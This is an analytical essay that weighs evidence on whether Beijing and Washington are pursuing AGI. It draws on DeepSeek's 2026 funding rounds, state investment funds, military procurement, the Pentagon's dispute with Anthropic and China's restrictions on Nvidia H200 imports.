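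In early May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The Next Web concluded that Beijing had apparently chosen DeepSeek as "one of its central bets in frontier AI". On 19 May *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026), published in Fortune, named the chip fund as the lead investor and stated that "The check came from the Chinese government." But the round had not closed, and The Information, a technology news site, had reported on 8 May that Liang planned to be the largest investor.

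When the round closed in June, Liang had put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The state investor, the AI fund, paid about 980 million yuan, which ultimately came from the chip fund. The early reports were therefore partly right about the origin of the state's money, but they were wrong about who led the round and gave the impression that the state had paid for much more of it.

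| Investor | Billion yuan | Share of the round | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | 39% | Yes |
| Tencent | about 10 | 20% | No |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | about 5 | 10% | No |
| State AI fund | 0.98 | 2% | Yes |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG and others | about 15 | 29% | No |

These amounts come mostly from anonymous sources, but they can be checked against company registrations. According to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the AI fund holds about 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, and a partnership that pools the other outside investors' money holds 8.52 per cent. If the fund paid 980 million yuan for its stake, the company was worth 350 billion yuan, which is also Caixin's valuation. At that price, the partnership's stake would have cost about 29.8 billion. Adding the AI fund's 0.98 billion and Liang's 20 billion gives 50.8 billion,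 which matches reports that the round raised more than 50 billion ($7.4 billion).

The individual shares match too. Tencent holds just over a third of the partnership, or about 10 billion yuan, and CATL and an affiliated investment firm hold 16.7 per cent, or about 5 billion. The state's 2 per cent is therefore one of the better-supported numbers in this dispute. The state supplied about 3 per cent of the money that did not come from Liang himself.

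The terms favoured the founder, Liang. Investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years. The AI fund, the only exception, invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

That exception shows the state had some bargaining power, but it gives the fund very little control. Liang held about 84 per cent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, before the round, and the partnership he manages has thirty times as many shares as the fund. A direct shareholder may learn more about the company than a member of the partnership, and the managers of a public fund may be unwilling to hand over money for five years with no vote. A board seat or a veto would matter more than the votes, but The Decoder mentions neither.

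### Did the state buy AGI research?

The published terms do not tie the money to progress towards AGI. Liang had told investors before the round that AGI research would come before short-term profit, so the AI fund knew the company's priorities when it invested. CATL, a battery maker that has been trying to sell power equipment to AI data centres, knew them too and invested five times as much as the fund, yet nobody infers from this that CATL has adopted AGI as its goal.

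DeepSeek would clearly have pursued the same aim without the state's money, since it had that aim before the state invested and the other investors supplied almost 50 billion yuan. The fund's 980 million yuan would not have gone far by itself. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China by October. At that price, the fund's money would buy about 410 chips. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips in early 2025, though those chips were less powerful.

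The amount the fund held back is better evidence of what Beijing wanted than the small effect of its investment. The fund had more than 50 billion yuan left, enough to pay for the entire round, and Liang was asking for money. A government set on AGI would probably have wanted to invest more than a billion.

The state may have tried to invest more. If the Financial Times was right about the talks in May, the chip fund considered a much larger role, and either the state or Liang decided against it. Liang had a reason to refuse because he wanted to keep control. If he did refuse, the state's small stake would be weaker evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI. His refusal would also show that in 2026 the founder of China's best-known AI lab could turn down the state as his main investor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state directs the lab.

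The worked example's probabilities for the share purchase suit a large stake. For a stake this small, probabilities of 0.5 under Explanation A (the state wants AGI), 0.6 under B (it wants broad AI strength) and 0.4 under C (it reacts to companies) seem more reasonable, because a fund that can invest only in AI would probably buy a small stake in DeepSeek whatever its government's aims. With the same starting probabilities as before, A would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, B would rise from 0.50 to 0.58 and C would fall from 0.30 to 0.23. On these numbers, the purchase hardly changes the probability that the state wants AGI, even though it is the most famous state investment in a Chinese AGI lab.

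### From 2 per cent to 27

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October 2026. State investors supplied 28 billion yuan of it, about 27 per cent, according to 智东西, which cites The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Across both rounds, the state's share was about 19 per cent.

This is much stronger evidence of state involvement than the June investment. But the AI fund, the investor with an explicit policy mandate, again put in only 1 billion yuan. State-owned companies accounted for almost all of the increase. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the financial firms CICC and Citic Securities each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

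Registrations again support the press reports. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), a new pooled partnership holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, which is valued at 615.5 billion yuan. China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity each supplied about 7.7 per cent of the funding, or roughly 8 billion yuan. At that valuation, the state's 28 billion yuan would have bought between 4 and 5 per cent of the company.

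Each of these companies could have had a business reason to invest. China Mobile sells cloud computing and already has a 26-billion-yuan fund that backs companies useful to its supply chain. Insurers invest the premiums they collect. DeepSeek had been valued at 350 billion yuan in June, so the first investors already had a large gain on paper. Beijing had also begun to restrict American investment in leading AI companies, which left more room for domestic buyers.

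The leadership can order state-owned companies to support DeepSeek, and the list of shareholders would look the same whether the companies were ordered to invest or chose to. Even if officials did give an order, their motive would be unclear, because they might want to protect a national champion or make sure that state telecom companies had a good model to sell.

DeepSeek didn't need the state's money to reach its original target either. Yicai Global reports that the company first sought 50 billion yuan and raised the target because of overwhelming demand. Private investors supplied about 77 billion, about 50% more than the company first sought. The state's 28 billion may have let DeepSeek buy more chips, whose price rose by about a quarter during the four months of fundraising. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended, so some of the money may stay unspent for years.

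### How state investors choose

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the data company PitchBook reported by Lazarus. The state also became more important in this period because other investors pulled back. Chinese AI deals were worth $23.3 billion in 2021 but $10 billion to $11 billion a year from 2024.

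A count of deals gives the same weight to a city fund's small investment in a medical software company as to a national fund's purchase of shares in DeepSeek. It also counts a fund that supplies 2 per cent of a round the same as one that supplies all of it. The median Chinese AI deal in 2026 was worth $7.4 million, far too little to train a leading model. The rise to 140 deals is therefore good evidence that the Chinese state wants an AI industry, but almost none about whether it is pursuing AGI.

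The funds' choice of companies is more informative. 战投观察 found at least 36 AI companies among the China Internet Investment Fund's 100 investments. Thirteen of them make AI chips, nine work on robots and six build large models. In April 2025, China Mobile presented a group of 21 AI companies from its fund's portfolio. Eleven develop applications, six work on computing power and only four work on models.

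PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao told Fortune that this pattern exists because the state knows it cannot match Nvidia and the other AI giants, so it puts money into the sectors it can most easily help, such as chips, computing infrastructure and other hardware. Explanation B predicts this. Under Explanation A, a patient government that wanted AGI might also start with chips, but it would have less reason to buy so many application companies.

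The funds' attitude to risk may matter too. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that growing state investment has set off a debate about how to balance risk and innovation. AGI research is a very risky investment, and a fund manager who has to justify losses to a ministry may prefer a company that already has customers. The AI fund promised to invest early and in small companies, yet it bought into DeepSeek after the company had become famous, at a valuation of 350 billion yuan.

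Labels such as "AGI" are a poor guide to what these portfolios contain. In 2018, the China Internet Investment Fund led a 600-million-yuan round in Unisound, a company that specialised in speech recognition. When Unisound listed in Hong Kong in June 2025, it became known as the exchange's "first AGI stock". A search for state investments in "AGI" would therefore find this one, although the fund made it years before ChatGPT.

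### Public computing power

Beijing also pays for computing power through the National Integrated Computing Network, which is meant to connect data centres across the country and use renewable energy from the western provinces. *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025), a summary of a RAND report, describes poorly built data centres and computing capacity that still lags far behind America's. The report finds more broadly that Chinese policymakers want a strong AI industry that raises productivity across the economy.

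Data centres have many uses, but a network spread over several provinces fits diffusion better than training frontier models. Training a frontier model usually requires thousands of chips in one place, with very fast connections between them, while many smaller sites can share the work of answering users' questions.

### American public money

The federal government's direct spending on AI is a tiny fraction of what American companies spend. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, about as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI each day in 2026 ($650 billion over the year).

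The defence request leaves out the Energy Department and the civilian research agencies, and it is two years older than the companies' figure. Even if all federal AI spending in 2026 were ten times the request, or $18 billion, it would be less than 3 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend.

What federal money there is has gone mainly to other purposes, such as military AI and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission projects in science.

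The US government has also started to buy shares in companies, which it used to do rarely outside a crisis. Lazarus describes the Trump administration's investments in semiconductor and rare-earth companies as a shift towards the Chinese approach. These stakes resemble the chip fund's more than the AI fund's. They secure supplies that AI companies, carmakers and the armed forces need, but give the government no share in a frontier lab.

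Low public spending is weaker evidence against a government AGI goal in the United States than it would be in China, because American companies are already paying to develop AGI. Congress set up a committee to study AGI instead of funding the programme the US-China commission had proposed, which is stronger evidence against such a goal.

### Comparing the totals

In the simplest comparison of spending, both governments look like minor investors. China's AI fund has about $9 billion for 13 years, which the four American companies would spend in five days. Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on AI in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, according to The Next Web. Its planned spending for 2026 alone equals more than half of the fund's capital.

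But a fund's size, a year's budget and a company's capital spending measure different things. The fund may hold its money until the late 2030s and may make a profit, while the Pentagon will not get its money back. The companies' $650 billion was planned spending when they announced it, and it will pay partly for data centres that earn money from ordinary customers.

Even totals for the same country can differ. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI sector attracted more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in six months. That is about four times PitchBook's recent annual totals. DeepSeek's June round explains only a sixth of it, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of funding as well as different periods.

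State ownership also makes the two countries' totals hard to compare. China Life's investment in DeepSeek counts as state money because the state controls the insurer. In the United States, public pension funds own shares in Microsoft and Alphabet, but nobody counts those shares as government spending on AI. Applying the definition used for China to the United States would raise the American total, while counting only government budgets would remove most of the 28 billion yuan from the Chinese total.

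Some public support never appears in an AI budget. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) argues that market data understate what China and the Gulf states can do, because their governments can order state companies to build unprofitable projects. One example is a power line from Sichuan to Jiangsu that took less than three years to build. China finished it in 2012, long before ChatGPT, so it cannot be evidence of an AGI goal, but such lines now help supply data centres with electricity. American governments also help in ways that spending totals leave out, such as offering federal land or letting companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income.

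By October 2026 a B300 server cost 19 million yuan in China, more than five times its price in most other countries, according to 智东西. A billion dollars would therefore buy less than a fifth as many of these servers in China. But Chinese salaries and construction costs are often lower, so no single exchange rate can correct for all these differences.

Because of these problems, the size of a government's total is a poor guide to its goal. A change in how China's AI fund invests would be easier to interpret. Its managers still have most of the 60 billion yuan. If they put half of it into one lab, on terms that required progress in general capabilities, it would be China's first large national investment with AGI as its stated purpose, though still small by American standards.

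## Government purchases and contracts

A government's purchasing records can be better evidence of its aims than its investments in AI labs, because a ministry has to write down what it wants when it buys a product. A state fund that buys shares in a lab gets a stake in whatever the lab decides to do.

A purchase usually begins with a tender, or "request for proposals", in which an agency invites companies to bid. The tender includes a specification of what the winner must deliver. The agency then announces the award. American awards often have a ceiling, which is the most the government may spend, and a much smaller "obligated" sum, which it has legally committed.

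Headlines tend to give a contract's maximum value, as in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*, from June 2025. The Defense Department had obligated just under $2 million by then (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, the total was still $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, although the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

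A contract's specification is better evidence of whether a government is pursuing AGI than its value, because an agency could spend $200 million on chatbots for its clerks or on an attempt to build AGI. A short description can also mislead. In October 2025 US Cyber Command made OpenAI a $3.5 million award that HigherGov lists as "AI platform training". The award was probably for lessons rather than for training a model, because its product code, U012, belongs to the federal category for education and training services.

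An agency that buys access to an existing model shows only that it wants to use AI. A contract would be strong evidence that the agency wanted AGI if it called for a system that no company was already building, one able to learn any office job from the instructions a new employee gets, and paid only if the system passed tests in fields its developer had not prepared for. A standing order for the best model on the market is harder to interpret, because the agency would receive more general models each year as companies made them, whether or not officials cared about generality.

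### The Pentagon's four agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had already signed in June. The department's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) wanted the companies to help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents carry out a series of tasks, for combat, intelligence and administration. It described its approach as "commercial-first" and said it aimed to speed up adoption of AI.

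OpenAI's agreement sounds more ambitious because it requires the company to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains". But OpenAI gave more ordinary examples: improving how service members and their families get health care, analysing data on programmes and purchases, and defending against cyberattacks. Kelly (2025), an executive at Google's public-sector business, likewise wrote about the department deploying Google's AI. On the same day, xAI joined a government purchasing list that lets any federal office buy its products, according to Mathews (2025).

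The department was therefore commissioning applications, like the defence ministry that orders a translation system from a lab whose founder wants AGI. It has a reason to welcome progress towards AGI, because agents that could handle any kind of work would be very useful to it. But the published descriptions include no test of general ability and no payment that depends on passing one.

A customer can also finance research it did not ask for if it spends enough, but these agreements made almost no difference to whether the companies could afford to pursue AGI. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to BusinessWorld. The full $200 million would equal about a week of that revenue, and the $2 million obligated would equal less than two hours. The four ceilings total $800 million, which is less than half a day of spending by the four biggest American spenders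 on AI.

Civilian agencies have mostly bought existing products. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, expanded a deal under which agencies get discounted access to ChatGPT and pay for what they use. GSA said the aim was to help agencies adopt AI at scale.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The agreement with Anthropic led to a public fight over who decides how the military may use an AI model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

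In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence.

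Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. He used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company challenged him in two courts.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

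Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that officials' actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing with the company how to use its new Mythos model.

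The case under the other law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

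On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could treat an American company as a security threat, and how far the consequences would reach. Nobody disputed that it could choose another supplier. Government lawyers described much narrower consequences than Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the California court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department.

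### Who sets the terms, and does it matter for AGI?

In June 2025, OpenAI said that everything the Pentagon did under their agreement had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. Seven months later, an order from Hegseth gave the power to set limits to the Pentagon, which wanted the law to be the only limit. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

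Anthropic had always had little control over how the military used its models. Its restrictions were clauses in a contract, and once the military had a model, the company could not see users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The government's control over Anthropic was also limited. It could stop buying from the company and damage its business, but it did not get Anthropic to change its terms. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

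The negotiations were about how soldiers and intelligence officers could use an existing model. In the California court's account, the department did not ask Anthropic for a more general model or faster research. The dispute is therefore good evidence about control over military AI, but not much evidence about whether Washington wants AGI.

The government's willingness to harm Anthropic is some evidence against an AGI goal, since a government determined to reach AGI would be reluctant to harm one of the few companies that might build it. But the government had three other frontier labs under contract, and if it expected AGI soon, it might want to establish early that no company could veto how AGI was used. Officials also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, so they had not given up on the company's technology.

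The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to state direction of a lab. Hegseth wanted to use the act to get Claude without the two restrictions. The threat would have been much stronger evidence of an AGI goal if he had proposed to make Anthropic train a more capable model, or hand over its researchers and chips for that purpose.

### What the Chinese military buys

Researchers at CSET have published two large studies of AI purchases by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Both cover 2023 and 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 award notices to find out who supplies the PLA. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, used more than 9,000 tenders to find out what the PLA wants. In both studies, they picked out AI-related documents with keyword searches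 and a language model, extracted the details with language models, and checked some results by hand.

About three-quarters of the award notices included a price. Those 2,090 contracts were worth $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is a 20 per cent increase, although the figure in the study is 16 per cent.

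In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, but state-owned companies won the larger contracts.

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract | Top supplier by number of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 | China Electronics Technology Group (90) |
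| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 | iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company (20) |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) |

Contracts of this size pay for software, equipment or a small research project, not for training a frontier model. The award notices often give few details beyond the amount. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", a title too vague to show what the algorithm does.

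The tenders are much more specific. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Another was for cameras that could identify people from the side of the face with up to 97 per cent accuracy, and a third was for a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of an epidemic. Many others were for finding American ships and submarines, choosing targets, or making and detecting deepfakes.

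In at least one tender, the PLA used more general language. It sought to combine "general and domain-specific intelligent models" that could work with video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. "General" here means "not specialised", as it does in the Five-Year Plan's sentence on large models. The PLA wanted several kinds of AI to work together and did not ask for a single system that matches people at most tasks.

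Many projects also had to be finished within three to six months, often on a small budget. Buyers who set such short deadlines are asking for something that suppliers can already make or nearly make. According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, a later Foreign Affairs article by the three researchers who did the tender study described a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". This fits Explanation B, that the state wants broad AI strength, although it is evidence about the army rather than the Politburo.

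### Systems based on DeepSeek

After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, military buyers began asking for its models by name. Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders that year and Alibaba's Qwen in only one, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of such documents from the previous six months. The PLA's purchasing website carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total.

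The uses vary widely. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one unit that wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths, and another that wanted one to control a group of unmanned vehicles. Police forces were also trying out DeepSeek, mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

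These purchases probably bring DeepSeek little money. Its models are open-weight, so a military unit can hire another company to install and adapt them. Private companies won most of the contracts that the Jamestown Foundation found. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computing systems run mainly on Huawei's processors.

DeepSeek also has less control over military users than Anthropic had. It released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software for almost any purpose, and it cannot take back a model that the PLA has already downloaded. The PLA does not need DeepSeek's cooperation to use its models, so that use is not evidence that the company is working for the state.

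As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial labs, not the Chinese government, are developing the country's most capable models. The PLA adapts those models once they are available. A leadership that wanted AGI might be content to leave the research to companies, but so might one that only wanted useful software for its army. The tenders for DeepSeek systems are about equally likely in both cases.

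### Buying Chinese

National purchasing rules are better evidence of the leadership's priorities than the tenders of individual army units. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun points out that the Five-Year Plan calls for the government to buy more Chinese innovations and to buy computing services. Sun adds that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price preference for domestic products.

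The preference would work as a discount when officials compare bids. Suppose a foreign server costs 100,000 yuan and a Chinese one costs 120,000. Officials would take 20 per cent off the Chinese price and treat it as 96,000, so the Chinese server would win on price. The government would still pay the full 120,000. A domestic product could cost almost 25 per cent more than a foreign one and still win on price.

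Sun cites Zhipu, a Chinese lab, as an example of how such rules steer companies without commanding them. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because it had to work with domestic hardware to have a realistic chance of winning large public contracts. Some data centres with Chinese AI chips reportedly pay as little as half the usual price for electricity.

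These incentives probably matter, but American export controls had also made the best foreign chips harder for Chinese companies to get, so Zhipu might have turned to Huawei's chips even without the prospect of public contracts. Sun's argument doesn't show how much of the change the purchasing rules caused.

A price preference shows that the government would accept higher prices, and perhaps worse products, to build up Chinese suppliers. Like the import limits in the worked example, this is evidence for Explanation B over an urgent AGI goal, but not over a patient one.

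Purchases of computing services are more ambiguous, because their significance depends on who gets to use the computers. According to Paul Triolo in the same forum, the plan supports leasing computing power and aims to reduce its cost for small and medium-sized companies, which would mainly help diffusion. But the plan also includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be more useful for training frontier models. If the government bought time on such a cluster and reserved it for one or two labs, that would be considerably better evidence of an AGI goal.

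The PLA's requests for computing power look modest. In May 2025, one of its laboratories sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to McFaul and Bresnick. That is enough to run those models but far too few to train a new frontier model.

### What public records miss

Neither country publishes its classified contracts. American agencies use AI in classified work. The CSET data on China contain only public documents, and McFaul and colleagues warn that the award notices they studied may not represent everything the PLA buys.

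The Chinese tenders are probably also a biased sample of military projects. The PLA publishes them partly to attract companies that have not worked with it before, so small experiments are likely to be over-represented. Probasco and colleagues do not mention AGI in their main findings, but they also found no requests for major weapons systems, which China certainly buys. A large AGI project could be missing from the tenders for the same reason.

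The tenders CSET studied are no longer available online. Because the material is sensitive, Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents and ask readers with questions to contact them. Other researchers therefore can't simply look up the Chinese wording. The wording matters because one word can mean either "general" or "general-purpose".

The researchers also define "AI-related" broadly, to include data collection, drones, virtual reality and factory automation. Tenders for maintaining computer networks seldom mentioned AI techniques, and ordinary security software could already do at least part of the work. Suppliers have a reason to describe such software as AI if doing so helps them win a contract, and officials who have been told to adopt AI have little reason to object. Since Trump's order of September 2026, US agencies may even describe it as "super intelligence".

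## Chips, model exports and control over companies

Decisions about chip sales are better evidence of a government's priorities than speeches, because either choice means giving up something the government wants. If Beijing lets Chinese labs buy more American chips, Chinese chipmakers lose customers. If Washington allows those sales, Nvidia earns more, but Chinese labs become stronger competitors.

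In February 2026, Chan used this reasoning to ask whether Beijing was secretly sprinting towards AGI. Chan expected a government doing so to let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, centralise the country's computing power, and push its labs towards closed models. Chan found Beijing doing none of these things, but wrote that a sudden shift would deserve attention.

### What the indicators can show

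Of the three, chip imports are the best evidence of whether a government is pursuing AGI. Frontier training needs large numbers of the most advanced chips, and Chinese factories could not supply them in 2026. A government that put AGI first would import chips even if that hurt Huawei. One that put self-reliance first would limit imports to protect Huawei, even if that slowed the labs, but so might a patient government that wanted AGI. Limiting imports also doesn't necessarily limit training, because Chinese companies can train models in other countries.

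Centralising computing power would be evidence that a government is pursuing AGI, because frontier training needs large clusters of chips and most other uses of AI do not. However, a government that wanted AGI would not need to take over data centres if its companies already had large enough clusters, as Microsoft and Google do in the United States.

Openness is the least reliable indicator. Chan assumes that a government racing to build AGI would keep its best models from its rivals, but a country that is slightly behind gives away little by publishing its models, and it gains users and outside help. Even a government that wanted AGI might wait until its labs were ahead before closing their models. A government might also close models for an unrelated reason, such as fear of hackers. The American companies with closed models made that decision themselves, so it doesn't show Washington's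 aims.

Chan's indicators are also better at ruling out a race to AGI than at confirming one. If Beijing had imported every chip on offer, it might have wanted AGI or just enough computing power for ordinary AI. Because the indicators test for a rush, they are weak evidence about a slower pursuit. In February, Chan concluded only that there was no "all-out, state-driven rush" to AGI. Two months later, Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI". The indicators support the February conclusion much better than this broader claim.

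### The chips Beijing kept out

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export limits in 2023. The Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Their doing so is only weak evidence that the Chinese government was not pursuing AGI, because the H20 was more useful for running models than for training them.

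The H200 is a better test. It was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Beijing then required the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

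For months the agency let almost nothing through. By May 2026 Nvidia had still earned no revenue from the H200 in China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing eased its position that month. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to state how many it needed and why Chinese chips would not meet its needs. Analysts described this as a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

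By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, but according to Tom's Hardware, the city lacks the electricity to run them.

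Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason, so the halt is not yet evidence about either government.

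Prices on the mainland give an idea of how much Beijing was giving up. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier. The chips in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 such servers, worth 450 billion yuan at that price, or more than seven times the capital of the national AI fund. The price would fall if so many arrived at once, but the sacrifice would still be large. A government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would be very unlikely to accept it.

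The way Beijing allocated the few imported chips it allowed is better evidence for an AGI goal. It let companies buy the better chips, H200s, for training, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Officials may have done so only because Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training. Still, a government that did not care about frontier models would have had little reason to make an exception for training.

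Chinese labs can also get around the import limits. Several China specialists attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and described what they learned in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They write that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips, which the labs use through partners abroad. People in the industry told them that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind the leading foreign chips. Keeping H200s off the mainland therefore hurt the top labs less than one would expect from the 450 billion yuan figure, and it let Beijing protect Huawei's home market without stopping frontier research.

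In the worked example, the probability of import limits was only 0.2 if the state wants AGI (Explanation A). The exception for training and the supply of chips abroad are reasons to raise that figure to perhaps 0.3. With the example's other figures unchanged, the import limits alone would then lower the probability that the state wants AGI from 0.20 to 0.13, instead of to 0.09. They are still evidence against such a goal, but not strong evidence.

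### What the computing network does

The National Integrated Computing Network has scheduling platforms that find spare capacity in existing data centres and send jobs there, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. For example, a company in Shanghai might have its data processed at a half-empty site in a western province. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has presented the network in *Qiushi* as a long-term project to make better use of scattered computing power, according to Chan.

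Local governments caused much of that scattering by racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. The Five-Year Plan gives central planners more control over where new capacity goes. It also promotes public cloud services, in which organisations rent computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei instead of running their own servers. Schaefer cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that the cloud utilisation rate is about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States.

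Schaefer sees these policies as a response to American export controls. Officials can do little more to speed up Chinese chip research, but they can stop people wasting the chips that China already has, which would help an AGI lab as well as a hospital.

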